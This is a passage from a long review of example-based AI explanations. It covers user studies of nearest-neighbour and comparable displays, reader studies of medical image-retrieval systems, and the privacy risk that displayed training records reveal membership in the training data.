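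The neighbours shown in the 2021 study had not produced the predictions, so their failure on dogs might have been due to a lack of faithfulness. A follow-up, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), suggests otherwise. One of its classifiers was plain k-NN with k = 20, and participants saw up to five of the 20 neighbours that determined the prediction.

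They also built classifiers that compare parts of images. The more successful version with bird users works as follows:

1. Find the 50 nearest training images to the new photograph.
2. Divide the photograph into 49 patches and find the matching patch for each in every one of the 50 images.
3. Rank the 50 by how similar their five best pairs of patches are.
4. Take a vote among the top 20.

The display shows five of the neighbouring images with boxes around the matching patches, so viewers can see whether the classifier compared beak with beak or sky with sky. Another group saw the same neighbours with the boxes hidden.

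After excluding poor submissions, the researchers had 354 people for ImageNet and 355 for a set of 200 bird species, about 60 for each display. Half of the labels were wrong. For birds, the reported accuracies and acceptance rates imply these figures (rounding affects the last digit):

| Display for bird species | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, confidence score only | 89.9% | 58.8% | 31.1 |
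| k-NN with its neighbours | 96.3% | 66.8% | 29.5 |
| Patch-matching classifier, boxes hidden | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.4 |
| Patch-matching classifier, boxes shown | 86.0% | 46.6% | 39.4 |

People who saw the k-NN neighbours accepted two-thirds of the wrong labels, more than people who saw no neighbours, even though those neighbours had voted for the prediction. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the classifier and still mislead people about whether its answer is right. In one case, both classifiers mistook a bird of the genus *Sayornis* for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the plain neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw the boxes rejected it.

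Nguyen and colleagues suggest several reasons. A nearest-neighbour search returns pictures that look like the query whether or not the prediction is right. The plain neighbours were also less varied than the re-ranked ones, so people had fewer differences to notice. The boxes sometimes showed that the classifier had matched parts of the background, which may have made people more sceptical.

The choice of which neighbours to show may also have contributed. The five pictures always came from the predicted species. If 11 of the 20 neighbours voted for that species and nine voted against it, a user saw five pictures supporting the prediction and a confidence score of 55%, but none of the nine others, which might have suggested the right answer. Su and colleagues suggested much the same rule for shortening a list of neighbours, and here it would have hidden the evidence that a sceptical user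 needed.

The boxes also led people to reject more correct labels. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and the group with no explanation had the highest accuracy, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for k-NN with its neighbours. Each classifier makes its own mistakes, so the groups judged different pictures, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others. This may explain the apparent contradiction with the 2021 result. The comparison between boxes shown and boxes hidden is more reliable because the classifier was the same.

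The researchers also tried dividing the work, so that people judged only the labels that the classifier was unsure about. For birds, this raised the accuracy of the patch-matching system from 85.5% to 86.3%. The ordinary network, with no explanations, reached 87.5% in the same arrangement. The boxes helped people catch errors, but not enough to make up for the patch-matching system's slightly lower accuracy as a classifier.

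### Showing where the model went wrong

Neighbours can also show how well the model does on similar cases. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants saw two similar training examples, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. In a hospital, such a display might show that the model had predicted readmission for two similar past patients, only one of whom was readmitted.

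Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified short biographies with a model's help. Scores for the importance of each feature increased over-reliance on the model and did not improve decisions. Showing people two neighbours reduced over-reliance, and those who saw them did better than either the model alone or people working without it.

The recordings suggest three reasons people overruled the model. Some already had a strong view of the answer, some noticed that the explanation relied on a feature they considered irrelevant, and some inferred from the examples that the model was unreliable on similar cases. People can hardly make the last inference when a display shows only neighbours that support the prediction.

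Two examples are not much evidence of reliability, however. If the model is right on 80% of similar cases and errors occur independently, a user will see at least one error 36% of the time. If it is right on only half of them, the user will still see no errors a quarter of the time. Models also tend to do better on their training examples than on new ones, so a clean record among training neighbours tends to overstate the model's accuracy on new cases. Cases held out of training would give a fairer impression, but the model would not have learned from them.

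The study was small, and most participants used AI tools often or considered themselves experts. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature scores at helping people decide when to rely on a model. The two teams used different tasks and different kinds of example, so these results do not settle whether examples in general are better.

### Adjusting each example

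When cases have many features, the nearest one may still differ in ways that matter. Estate agents handle this by finding similar houses that have sold, called comparables, and adjusting each price for the differences from the house they are valuing. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's own predictions to work out the adjustments.

In one of their screens, the house in question has 910 square feet of living area. A comparable with 1,180 square feet sold for $600,000. The software changes one feature of the comparable at a time and shows the effect on the price:

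| Change to the comparable | Adjustment | Running price |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $600,000 |
| Reduce the living area to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Raise the condition score from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Move it slightly closer to the city centre | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

A second comparable sold for $710,000, which the software adjusts to $662,300. It then averages the two adjusted prices, giving slightly more weight to the more similar house, and estimates $620,200. The adjustment steps are called a trace because they follow the model's predictions from the comparable to the house in question. The value of an extra square foot can therefore differ between small and large houses. Unlike plain neighbours, a trace shows how much each difference matters to the model.

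Zhang and colleagues recruited 330 people online to estimate house prices or salaries. Each person saw the comparables either alone or with one of three additions: a simple formula fitted to them, adjustments from straight-line approximations, or traces. Participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value, rather than accepting or rejecting a prediction, and the researchers took the midpoint as the estimate.

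People with traces made significantly smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than people with the other three displays, who did about equally well. People did better with two comparables than with one, but errors rose again from three to four. This suggests a practical limit on how many neighbours to show, at least in a crowded table of figures.

The experiment had no group without comparables, so it cannot show whether neighbours help at all. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from understanding, because the screen displayed the adjusted estimate. Participants who copied an estimate better than their own would have made smaller errors even if they had not understood the model. In an earlier trial with 25 students, a participant described following the estimate after checking that the adjustments went in a sensible direction. The researchers could have tested whether people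 had learned how the model values houses by hiding the estimate or asking for predictions about a new house.

In the example above, the model predicted $504,600, below the estimate of $620,200. The estimate starts from real sale prices, and the model had undervalued both comparables, by about 8% and 11%. Some students used such errors directly. One raised an estimate above the model's prediction because the model had undervalued every comparable, the same kind of inference that Chen and colleagues observed. When the errors went in both directions, the students found them hard to use.

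The four groups in the main experiment rated the comparables about equally easy to use, and differences in perceived helpfulness did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance. There was little sign in these ratings that one display had made participants more accurate.

### When examples persuade without informing

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) measured persuasion separately. They define an explanation's persuasive power as its capacity to convince someone to follow advice, whether or not the advice is correct. Healthy volunteers imagined they had type 1 diabetes and received a computer's advice on their insulin dose. Some also saw two past situations, one that closely resembled the present one and in which the same advice had worked, and a contrasting one in which different advice had worked. Others saw an if-then rule, and a control group saw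 no explanation.

Both examples of past success and rules seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Neither improved their decisions, though rules slightly improved their understanding of the system. Van der Waa and colleagues had expected rules to be less persuasive than examples. They suggest that both explanations gave details about a single decision without the reasons behind it. A user could learn that the advice had worked on a similarly cold day without learning why temperature matters, or when something else matters more.

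Persuasion can be harder to interpret when people rate an error instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) describes an experiment by Kenny, Quinn and Keane in which people rated a network's readings of handwritten digits, 80% of which were correct. Showing people the nearest neighbours did not change their ratings of correct readings or their overall trust in the system, but it did make them rate wrong readings as more correct, or "less incorrect" in the words of *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022). When the neighbours show why a network read a 6 as a 0, as in Keane and Kenny's example, people may reasonably judge the network more leniently. But someone who had to act on the reading would still be worse off for believing it.

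The effort of checking may explain part of the difference between tasks. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) studied over-reliance using mazes and an AI that was right exactly 80% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' summary of the account, people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI. People can compare a bee-eater with three lorikeets at a glance, but most lack the knowledge to compare two similar breeds of dog, so they see only the resemblance, which favours the prediction.

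Contrasting examples might help, since they show a viewer what the alternative looks like. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) sorts influential training examples into four groups, according to whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they have the same label as the case. It chooses a few from each group that are influential, similar to the case and different from one another. When a network classified a fish as a dog, the supporting examples were dogs with people and the opposing ones were fish with people, which suggested that the network associated people with dogs. The researchers then found other photographs of fish with people that the network had misclassified.

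In their user study, 33 unpaid volunteers, from master's students to professors, rated the explanations. Most agreed that the explanations helped them understand the predictions, and all agreed that the contrast improved their understanding. The study does not show whether the explanations help people judge predictions, because the volunteers had no labels to accept or reject, and one would expect high ratings even for explanations that only persuade people. The researchers also deliberately left out rival methods, because participants might have guessed which method the researchers preferred.

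A placebo would show whether the neighbours' similarity to the input contributes to their effect on users. Nguyen and colleagues included one for heatmaps in 2021. One of their three kinds of heatmap came from a separate program that marked the most prominent object without using the classifier, and its users were about as accurate as those with real heatmaps. For neighbours, the equivalent would be random examples with the predicted label, displayed as if they were the nearest. If these increased acceptance of wrong labels as much as the real neighbours did, the effect would come from seeing any examples that agree with the prediction, not from their similarity to the input.

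## Studies of doctors who are shown similar cases

Nearest training examples misled lay people who did not know enough to compare them, such as those judging similar breeds of dog. Doctors know enough to compare medical images, and companies already sell software that shows them similar past cases. Researchers have tested such software mainly in reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose a set of cases with and without an aid.

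Most of this software only retrieves similar cases and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, so there is no prediction for the cases to explain. A good result then means that similar cases help doctors reach a diagnosis, but not necessarily that they help doctors judge a model's diagnosis.

### How a search works

Content-based image retrieval searches a collection by what the images look like instead of by their text labels. Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, describe a prototype for chest CT scans from the Vienna company contextflow, where some of the researchers worked. A search has five steps:

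1. The radiologist draws a rectangle around tissue that looks abnormal.
2. A neural network turns the marked patch into a list of coordinates.
3. The software estimates which three of 19 patterns the patch most probably shows. One of these is honeycombing, in which clusters of small cysts replace normal lung.
4. For each of the three patterns, the software looks for the stored patches at the smallest Euclidean distance from the marked one.
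5. The screen shows the scans that contain those patches, along with a list of diseases that can cause the pattern and links to reference articles.

The store contains over five billion patches from 6,542 anonymised scans. Measuring the distance to every patch would take too long, so the software sorts them in advance, first by rough position in the embedding and then by exact position. A search takes less than a second.

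Experts had labelled the patterns in these scans, and training moved patches with the same pattern closer together. "Similar" scans are therefore likely to show the same pattern, which several diseases can share. The scans on the screen come from the system's training data, so they could help explain why it identified a particular pattern. They cannot explain a diagnosis, because the system does not make one and the stored scans in this version had no diagnoses.

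Similar Patient Search, a Siemens Healthineers product, attaches a diagnosis to each case it retrieves. It searches a reference library of more than 800 CT scans covering almost 80 lung diseases, and lists the diseases of the retrieved cases in order of similarity, with the most similar case first. No separate model makes a prediction, but if a doctor treats the first disease on the list as a suggestion, the retrieved scans are the actual reason it ranks first.

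### Large and small gains on lung scans

Interstitial lung diseases are a group of more than 200 disorders that inflame or scar the lungs. Most are very rare, and many look alike on a CT scan.

*Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues, 2021) tested the Siemens product on 50 scans showing 24 diseases. One of the researchers worked for Siemens. The readers were three final-year medical students and three residents, who are doctors in specialist training. They diagnosed all the scans unaided, then diagnosed them again two months later with the system, in random order. The students' scores rose from 18%, 28% and 44% to 84%, 82% and 90%. The residents' rose from 56%, 56% and 70% to 94%, 90% and 96%.

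Memory is unlikely to explain much of this, since nobody told the readers which answers were right. The students' average also rose on a stricter scale, from 26.0% to 81.3%. That scale gave full marks only for a single correct answer, while the more lenient scoring let readers name up to three diseases and gave credit if any was correct.

A more serious problem is that the system, besides showing similar scans, let readers open a textbook entry on each disease and filter the list by characteristics such as smoking or chronic illness. Pogarell and colleagues write that, without the system, readers who did not know a disease could only guess. A student who has never heard of a disease might benefit just from seeing its name in a list. The experiment had no group that used only the textbook, so it cannot show how much the similar scans contributed.

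The choice of patients also helped the system, because the researchers selected only diseases that the library contained and then picked representative scans by hand. The library covered 79 diseases, so it would have contained no correct match for a patient with one of the family's other disorders.

Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, tested the same product under harder conditions. Their readers saw no medical history, but could consult books and websites in every session. Two residents read one set of 14 patients without the system and again six weeks later with it. They also read a second set of 14 patients twice, using the system whenever they wanted. An expert radiologist read both sets once, with the system.

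In the researchers' main result, the residents were right 53.6% of the time with the system and 35.7% without it. These figures come from different patients, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the same patients, the residents' correct answers rose from 10 of 28 (35.7%) to 13 (46.4%). One resident gave all three extra correct answers, and the other got 5 out of 14 both times. The reported rise in high-confidence diagnoses, from 32.2% to 50.0%, also comes from comparing different patients. On the same patients, the residents were highly confident about 9 of 28 diagnoses in both sessions.

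Böttcher and colleagues also cite a 2023 test of the same product by Haubold's team, which gives three sets of results to compare:

| Test of the Siemens product | Readers | Correct without it | Correct with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 students | 30.0% | 85.3% | 55.3 |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 residents | 60.7% | 93.3% | 32.7 |
| Haubold's team | residents | 18.4% | 33.6% | 15.2 |
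| Böttcher and colleagues, same patients | 2 residents | 35.7% | 46.4% | 10.7 |

The gain was smallest when readers could look things up in both sessions. Böttcher and colleagues suggest this as one reason they found a smaller improvement than Haubold's team, whose readers had no other sources in the first session. Another reason they give is that their study included only a few common diseases, and retrieval may help more with rare ones.

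### Does it save time?

In the first set of patients, when residents had to use the system, their median time looking at the scan fell from 104 to 54 seconds and their median time searching for information rose from 31 to 81 seconds. Their total time fell from 166 to 145 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The second set serves as a check because its conditions were the same in both sessions. There, too, the residents spent less time looking at the scans in the later session, and their total time fell from 159 to 102.5 seconds. Some of the time saved must therefore have come from practice or from having seen the scans before. Böttcher and colleagues report that Haubold's team found the system slowed readers by 34% at first, but by only 7% in the second half of the cases.

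Röhrich and colleagues avoided the problem of repeated scans. Four residents and four fully trained radiologists each read 27 scans without the contextflow system, then 27 different scans with it. Each of the 108 scans had four readers, two in each phase. The radiologists could use books and websites throughout, and could choose whether to use the system when it was available.

| Readings | Correct without the system | Correct with it available | Average time without | Average time with |
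|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist looked nothing up | 52.9% of 121 | 58.3% of 60 | 186 s | 115 s |
| Radiologist looked something up | 34.7% of 95 | 42.2% of 154 | 398 s | 264 s |
| All readings | 44.9% of 216 | 46.7% of 214 | 279 s | 222 s |

The reported 31.3% reduction in reading time is an estimate from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between readers and for whether they looked anything up. The unadjusted average fell by 20%.

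The first row of the table suggests that the system was not the only reason the radiologists became faster. In the second phase they used the system for every search, so the readings in this row, which involved no search, did not involve it. These readings still became faster. Practice may have helped, because pandemic delays put the second phase 9 to 15 months after the first, and the radiologists read hundreds more chest scans in their normal work in between. In the second phase, they may also have searched on all but the easiest scans.

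Röhrich and colleagues describe a trend from 34.7% to 42.2% as an improvement in overall accuracy, but these figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up. Across all readings, accuracy rose by less than two percentage points.

Accuracy improved more in each group of readings than in all readings combined, probably because the groups changed. Radiologists looked something up in 72% of readings with the system available, compared with 44% without it. Suppose the additional searches were for scans of medium difficulty. Moving these scans out of the "nothing" group leaves only the easy ones there, and adding them to the "something" group makes that group easier on average. Accuracy then rises in both groups even if no radiologist gives a better answer.

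The study does not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers chose the number of scans to detect a gain of 12 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a gain of three or four points.

### Searching the whole lung

A doctor who has to mark a region can mark the wrong one. In Böttcher and colleagues' study, one resident marked 2.3 regions per patient on average, while the other resident and the expert usually marked one. They often marked different parts of the same lung, so their searches for the same patient started from different images.

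Oosawa, Kurosaki and colleagues (2025), in *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT*, remove this step. Their prototype, from Fujifilm, labels every point in the lungs with one of 28 findings, such as honeycombing or normal lung. It then calculates the amount of each finding in 33 overlapping regions, from the whole lung down to small sections, and compares these amounts with those in stored scans. The formula gives more weight to heavily diseased regions, so a region that is 90% diseased counts about seven times as much as one that is 10% diseased.

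The researchers argue that showing similar scans avoids the black-box problem because users can judge the similarity for themselves. Users can judge the similarity, but they cannot see the 28-way classification or the weights that determined which scans appeared.

No doctors used the system to make diagnoses in this evaluation. The paper's first author, a Fujifilm engineer, rated how closely the retrieved scans resembled the originals, with an average score of 4.37 out of 5. The team then checked whether the top five results had the same broad label as the query, using a library of 301 patients whose scans were not used to train the AI. The last column below gives the share of the library with each label, which is roughly what a random search would achieve.

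| Patient's label | Retrieved cases with the same label | Library cases with that label |
|---|---|---|
| Interstitial lung disease | 94% | 61% |
| Other lung disease | 64% | 39% |
| Usual interstitial pneumonia | 86% | 30% |
| No usual interstitial pneumonia | 83% | 70% |

Doctors need to recognise usual interstitial pneumonia, a pattern of lung scarring, because it affects the diagnosis. The system was good at finding other patients who had it. Its score for patients without it was almost as high, at 83%, but this is less impressive because a random search would have scored about 70%.

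For one patient with tuberculosis, all five retrieved cases had interstitial lung disease. The same happened for a patient with aspiration pneumonia, which people get from inhaling food or fluid. The library had no other patient with aspiration pneumonia, so no correct match was possible, but the system still returned five cases because k-NN always returns a fixed number. Oosawa and colleagues acknowledge that they still need an experiment with readers.

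### Opposite results for skin lesions

The largest reader study of retrieval found no benefit. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people online. More than half were qualified dermatologists, and most of the rest were doctors in training or general practitioners. Participants looked at magnified photographs of skin lesions and chose among seven diagnoses, such as melanoma or an ordinary mole. They first answered unaided, then saw one of several kinds of support and could change their answer.

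One kind of help gave a neural network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, and it raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Another showed similar photographs from the network's training data, chosen by the cosine between their features and those of the new image, and it did not improve accuracy. People took an average of 16.5 seconds with the photographs, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and they enlarged fewer of the pictures as they worked through the cases.

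Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023) found a large benefit in a smaller study in Zurich, *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*. One experienced dermatologist and eight residents each diagnosed 100 photographs. After a day's break, they diagnosed them again, this time rotated by 180 degrees and shown with the six most similar images from the public collection that Tschandl's team had used. The researchers had trained their own network on that collection. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%.

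The two teams may have got different results because they displayed the neighbours differently. After only a one-day break, people could remember a photograph they had doubts about and reconsider it, but that alone seems unlikely to have added almost 23 percentage points.

Tschandl and colleagues showed users the four most similar images for each of seven diagnoses, so everyone saw 28 pictures whatever the network had concluded. The labels were therefore no clue to the diagnosis, and users had to compare the pictures. In the Zurich study, users saw the six closest images whatever their diagnosis, each in a frame coloured to show it. If five of the six frames were the colour for "mole", a user could see the result of a k-NN vote without examining the pictures.

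The majority vote among the six images' labels was right 89.2% of the time, and seven of the nine participants scored lower than they would have by copying it. The vote was based on these images, so in that sense they did explain it. But the experiment cannot show whether people learned anything from the pictures or simply followed the labels. Showing the six labels without the pictures would have separated the two effects.

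The probabilities in the larger study may have worked in a similar way. Users who saw them reached 77.0%, close to the network's own score of 77.7% when every diagnosis is equally common. In both studies, an aid helped when it conveyed the algorithm's answer, and in the larger study, pictures that did not convey it were no help.

The mix of cases also differed. Tschandl's team used equal numbers of all seven diagnoses, whereas almost 80% of the Zurich photographs were ordinary moles. On average, 95% of the six images the Zurich search retrieved for a mole were also moles, but only 69% of those retrieved for a melanoma were melanomas. The overall accuracy of the vote therefore mostly measures how well it recognises harmless lesions.

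The aid reduced both kinds of mistake about melanoma. Unaided, participants missed 21 of 64 melanomas and wrongly diagnosed 171 other lesions as melanoma. When shown similar images, they missed 14 and wrongly diagnosed 81. The share of their melanoma diagnoses that were correct rose from 20% to 38%.

### A past patient in support of a recommendation

Doyle and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, describe software that helps emergency doctors decide which young children with bronchiolitis, a viral infection, to admit to hospital. The software bases its recommendation on a comparison between the child and previous patients. It displays a past case that supports the recommendation, a short text comparing the two children, and a confidence estimate. Doyle and Cunningham conclude from a clinical evaluation that this kind of explanation makes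 the system more useful to practitioners.

*Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool* (Walsh, Doyle and colleagues, 2008) includes a sample output in which the software recommends admitting a child and shows an earlier patient who was slightly older and had responded better to treatment. The argument is that if a child in better condition needed a hospital bed, this one does too. The software shows the case that best supports its recommendation, which is not necessarily the most similar one.

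The earlier child also had more difficulty breathing before treatment, a difference that weakens the argument. Doyle, in *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, explains that the accompanying text can point out what makes a case less suitable. A row of similar pictures lacks this safeguard. However, the text leaves out other similar children who went home.

The evaluation could not show whether the explanations improved decisions, because clinicians received the output only on their next shift, after they had decided. The researchers chose this delay to avoid influencing treatment. The clinicians then rated how useful the output was. Two specialists in bronchiolitis rated the same output for all 109 children in the analysis.

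Walsh and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The treating clinicians and the two specialists agreed moderately on whether the recommendation was right, with kappas of 0.49 to 0.56. The specialists' agreement with each other on whether the past case was useful was no better than chance (−0.01). One specialist agreed somewhat with the treating clinicians about its usefulness (0.36), and the other did not (−0.02). The treating clinicians also rated the system higher than the specialists did. A developer who asked only one expert whether the explanations were useful could therefore get an answer that other doctors would not share.

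### When the retrieved cases are misleading

In Zurich, similar images led participants to correct 224 wrong diagnoses and abandon 20 correct ones. In 12 of those 20, the participant's new, wrong answer matched the diagnosis for most of the retrieved images.

Participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 12 of the 900 readings, which Gassner and colleagues take as a sign that the system does not make people confidently wrong. But the majority label of the retrieved images was wrong in only about 97 readings, and all 12 changes came from these. The researchers do not report how many of the 97 began with a correct answer that the participant could abandon, so the study does not show how easily misleading neighbours sway a doctor. The lung studies do not report how often readers abandoned correct answers.

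Confidence ratings are more reassuring, because participants who were still wrong with the aid were usually less sure. On a five-point scale, average confidence in correct diagnoses rose from 3.35 to 4.03 with the aid, while average confidence in wrong ones rose only from 2.72 to 2.90.

Tschandl and colleagues directly tested the effect of bad advice, but only advice given as probabilities. When the network was right, they sometimes swapped its probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. Among 155 participants, accuracy rose by a median of 9.5% with the normal probabilities and fell by a median of 6.3% with the swapped ones. Even the most experienced group did worse with the false advice.

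Seeing similar cases might protect doctors better from misleading pictures, since a dermatologist can see that a retrieved melanoma looks different from the lesion in question. But a search picks images because they look like the lesion, so its mistakes will tend to be convincing. Researchers could settle this by repeating the same experiment with swapped neighbours, showing doctors the closest images with a wrong diagnosis and counting how often they change a correct answer.

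Some misleading results are predictable from what a library leaves out. The Siemens library contains no healthy lungs, so a search that starts from normal tissue returns only examples of disease. Böttcher and colleagues consider this a minor risk because the residents in their study recognised every normal scan. But the study included only four healthy patients, and less experienced users might not do as well.

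### The burden of proof

The high burden of proof that Chen and Shah mention includes showing that the software improves care, and these experiments are far from showing that.

In every comparison with and without an aid, the doctors read the cases unaided first, so any benefit from practice or a second look is credited to the aid. Having half of the readers start with the aid would correct for this. Every study except the one by Tschandl's team also had only three to nine readers, too few to represent doctors in general. In the study with two residents, one improved and the other did not.

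No one followed patients to see whether they were better off. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) similarly criticises early comparisons between neural networks and dermatologists because their designs could not determine whether the software would reduce missed cancers or unnecessary procedures. Fewer false alarms about melanoma should mean fewer needless operations, but the Zurich study did not test this, because its participants labelled photographs from an existing collection and did not examine patients or decide whether to operate.

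Tschandl and colleagues came closer to real decisions by asking 11 doctors to reconsider patients they had previously treated, without telling them that the patients had been theirs. After seeing the network's probabilities, the doctors switched from removal to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions. The team did not repeat this test with similar images in place of the probabilities. They urge regulators to have such systems tested under real conditions by the people who will use them.

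A laboratory may have confirmed the disease in every retrieved case, but the new patient may have a different disease that looks the same. Doctors usually have further evidence, such as blood tests or a biopsy, that can reveal the error, but sometimes they rely on the image instead. Pogarell and colleagues note that doctors can diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious lung disease, without a surgical biopsy if a CT scan shows the pattern of usual interstitial pneumonia and the clinical context fits. If similar scans wrongly persuaded a doctor that the pattern was present, the patient might never have the biopsy that would have exposed the mistake.

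## What displayed neighbours reveal about people in the training data

A doctor who looks at similar past cases sees the records of other patients, who don't benefit from the explanation. Leaving out their names may not protect them, because their measurements or images can be enough to identify them.

Researchers mostly study such leaks as membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That fact can be sensitive by itself. If a hospital trains a model only on people with diabetes, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has diabetes.

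### Hints and records

Most explanations only hint at whether a case was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about cases they trained on, and explanations can reflect that confidence. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with counterfactual explanations. A case that the model classifies confidently usually needs a bigger change to get a different prediction, so a big change suggests, but doesn't prove, that the case was in the training data. Some new cases are easy to classify too. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), which compares 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, reports that counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership guesses from 58% to 77% in Ezzeddine's test on brain-wave recordings.

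An observer who sees nearest neighbours doesn't have to guess. Suppose someone knows that patient A has a frailty of 4 and a severity of 5, and enters those scores as if for a new patient. The system displays A's record at a distance of zero, along with the outcome, "readmitted". The observer now knows that the record is in the training data and what happened to the patient. If the closest record had been any further away, the observer would have known that no such record was in the data, because an identical one would have come first. (A fast approximate search could occasionally miss it.)

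The match identifies a record with certainty, but many patients could score 4 and 5, and the record could belong to any of them. Two patients are much less likely to agree on a hundred measurements, so a match on a detailed record usually points to one person.

Someone can see A's record without knowing A's scores in advance. The query for the new patient at (4, 4) returned A, B and C, so even a doctor who asks in good faith sees three other people's records.

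The number of records on the screen limits how fast a system can expose its training data. If each query displays k records, then q queries display at most q × k different ones. Exposing all n records therefore requires

q ≥ n / k.

With k = 3, exposing all five patients takes at least two queries, and two are enough. The query (4, 4) displays A, B and C, and the query (8, 9) displays E, D and B. For 2,000 records with five displayed per query, the minimum is 400 queries, which a busy hospital could reach in ordinary use. Exposing everyone would normally take many more, because the same records appear repeatedly, as B does here.

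### Records that appear in their own explanations

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) made the best-known measurements of this kind of leak in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. They displayed the most influential training examples instead of the nearest ones.

They used three datasets. One contained records of diabetic patients from 130 US hospitals, and the task was to predict readmission within 30 days. Another came from the 1994 US census, and the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The third consisted of photographs of dogs and fish, which a neural network had turned into lists of numbers. Each model was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

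These models were small enough for the researchers to retrain them without each record in turn, so they could measure influence directly instead of estimating it. They then requested an explanation of the prediction for each training record and checked whether the explanation included that record. They repeated the experiment ten times for each dataset.

| Training data | Features | Appeared when 1 record shown | When 5 shown | When 10 shown |
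|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hospital patients | 127 | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| 1,800 photographs | 2,048 | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| 2,000 people in the income data | 104 | 10% | 21% | 28% |

An observer who sees a patient's record on the screen knows that it is in the hospital data. But if half of the patients an observer asks about are in the data and the display shows five records, a patient whose record doesn't appear still has a 27% chance of being in the data. A nearest-neighbour display would remove this doubt, because a record is always at distance zero from itself. All the percentages in the table would be 100, except where there are too many identical records to fit on the screen.

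Shokri and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. As it grew, the share of records that appeared in their own explanations fell slowly, but the number of such records rose.

The same paper tested explanations that score each feature by how much a small change in it would affect the prediction. On the hospital and income data, attacks that used these scores did no better than random guessing. Those tests used neural networks trained on different amounts of data, so the comparison is not exact. But it suggests that a hospital could test its model for membership leaks, find none, and still expose most of its patients by displaying training examples.

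Oksuz and colleagues recommend measuring how many members an attack identifies while wrongly naming very few other people. By this measure, explanations that display training records expose far more members than those that only hint at them. One attack on counterfactuals identified 5.13% of the members of a credit dataset, with false alarms for 1% of non-members. Another, which used maps of the important parts of photographs, identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members, with false alarms for 0.1% of non-members. Explanations that displayed five influential records revealed 63% of the members of the hospital dataset, with no false alarms. These attacks used different data and models, but differences between datasets are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

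### Who was most exposed

The averages conceal large differences between groups. These are some of the results with five records shown:

| Group | Share of its dataset | Appeared in own explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All hospital patients | 100% | 63% |
| Children under ten | 0.2% | 100% |
| Asian American patients | 0.6% | 70% |
| African American patients | 19% | 66% |
| White patients | 75% | 62% |
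| All photographs | 100% | 24% |
| Birds | 0.6% | 84% |
| Clownfish | 1% | 30% |
| Everyone in the income data | 100% | 21% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 40% |
| Black people | 10% | 16% |
| People under 20 | 5% | 1% |

Every child under ten in the hospital data appeared in the explanation of their own prediction, but there were only about four such children (0.2% of 2,000 records). The bird figure comes from about 11 photographs in each training set. Shokri and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Most differences between ethnic groups in the hospital data are only a few percentage points.

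Their explanation is that unusual records have more influence on training. Few other records can stand in for an outlier, and earlier research had found that models tend to memorise outliers. The photographs that kept appearing included a bear, a bird and a beaver eating fish, all labelled as fish.

Belonging to a small group does not by itself expose a record. In the full income data, only 3 of the 2,510 people under 20 earned more than $50,000, and none of the three was in any training set. Everyone under 20 in the training sets therefore earned $50,000 or less, and removing any one of them hardly affected the model. Black people in the data were also less likely than average to earn more than $50,000, which may be why their records appeared less often.

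A display of nearest neighbours might expose different people than an influence display does. Among the five patients, E appeared in the influence display but not in the similarity display. A search by distance will show an outlier mainly to people with similar measurements. But a query from a member of a small group will tend to return other members of that group, and they may be easy to identify. Whenever a parent asks about a seven-year-old with diabetes, the neighbours may well include some of the same four children. Shokri and colleagues did not test this kind of search.

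### Rebuilding the training data

Membership inference requires the observer to already have a record to check. In dataset reconstruction, the observer starts with none of the records and tries to recover as many as possible from the explanations.

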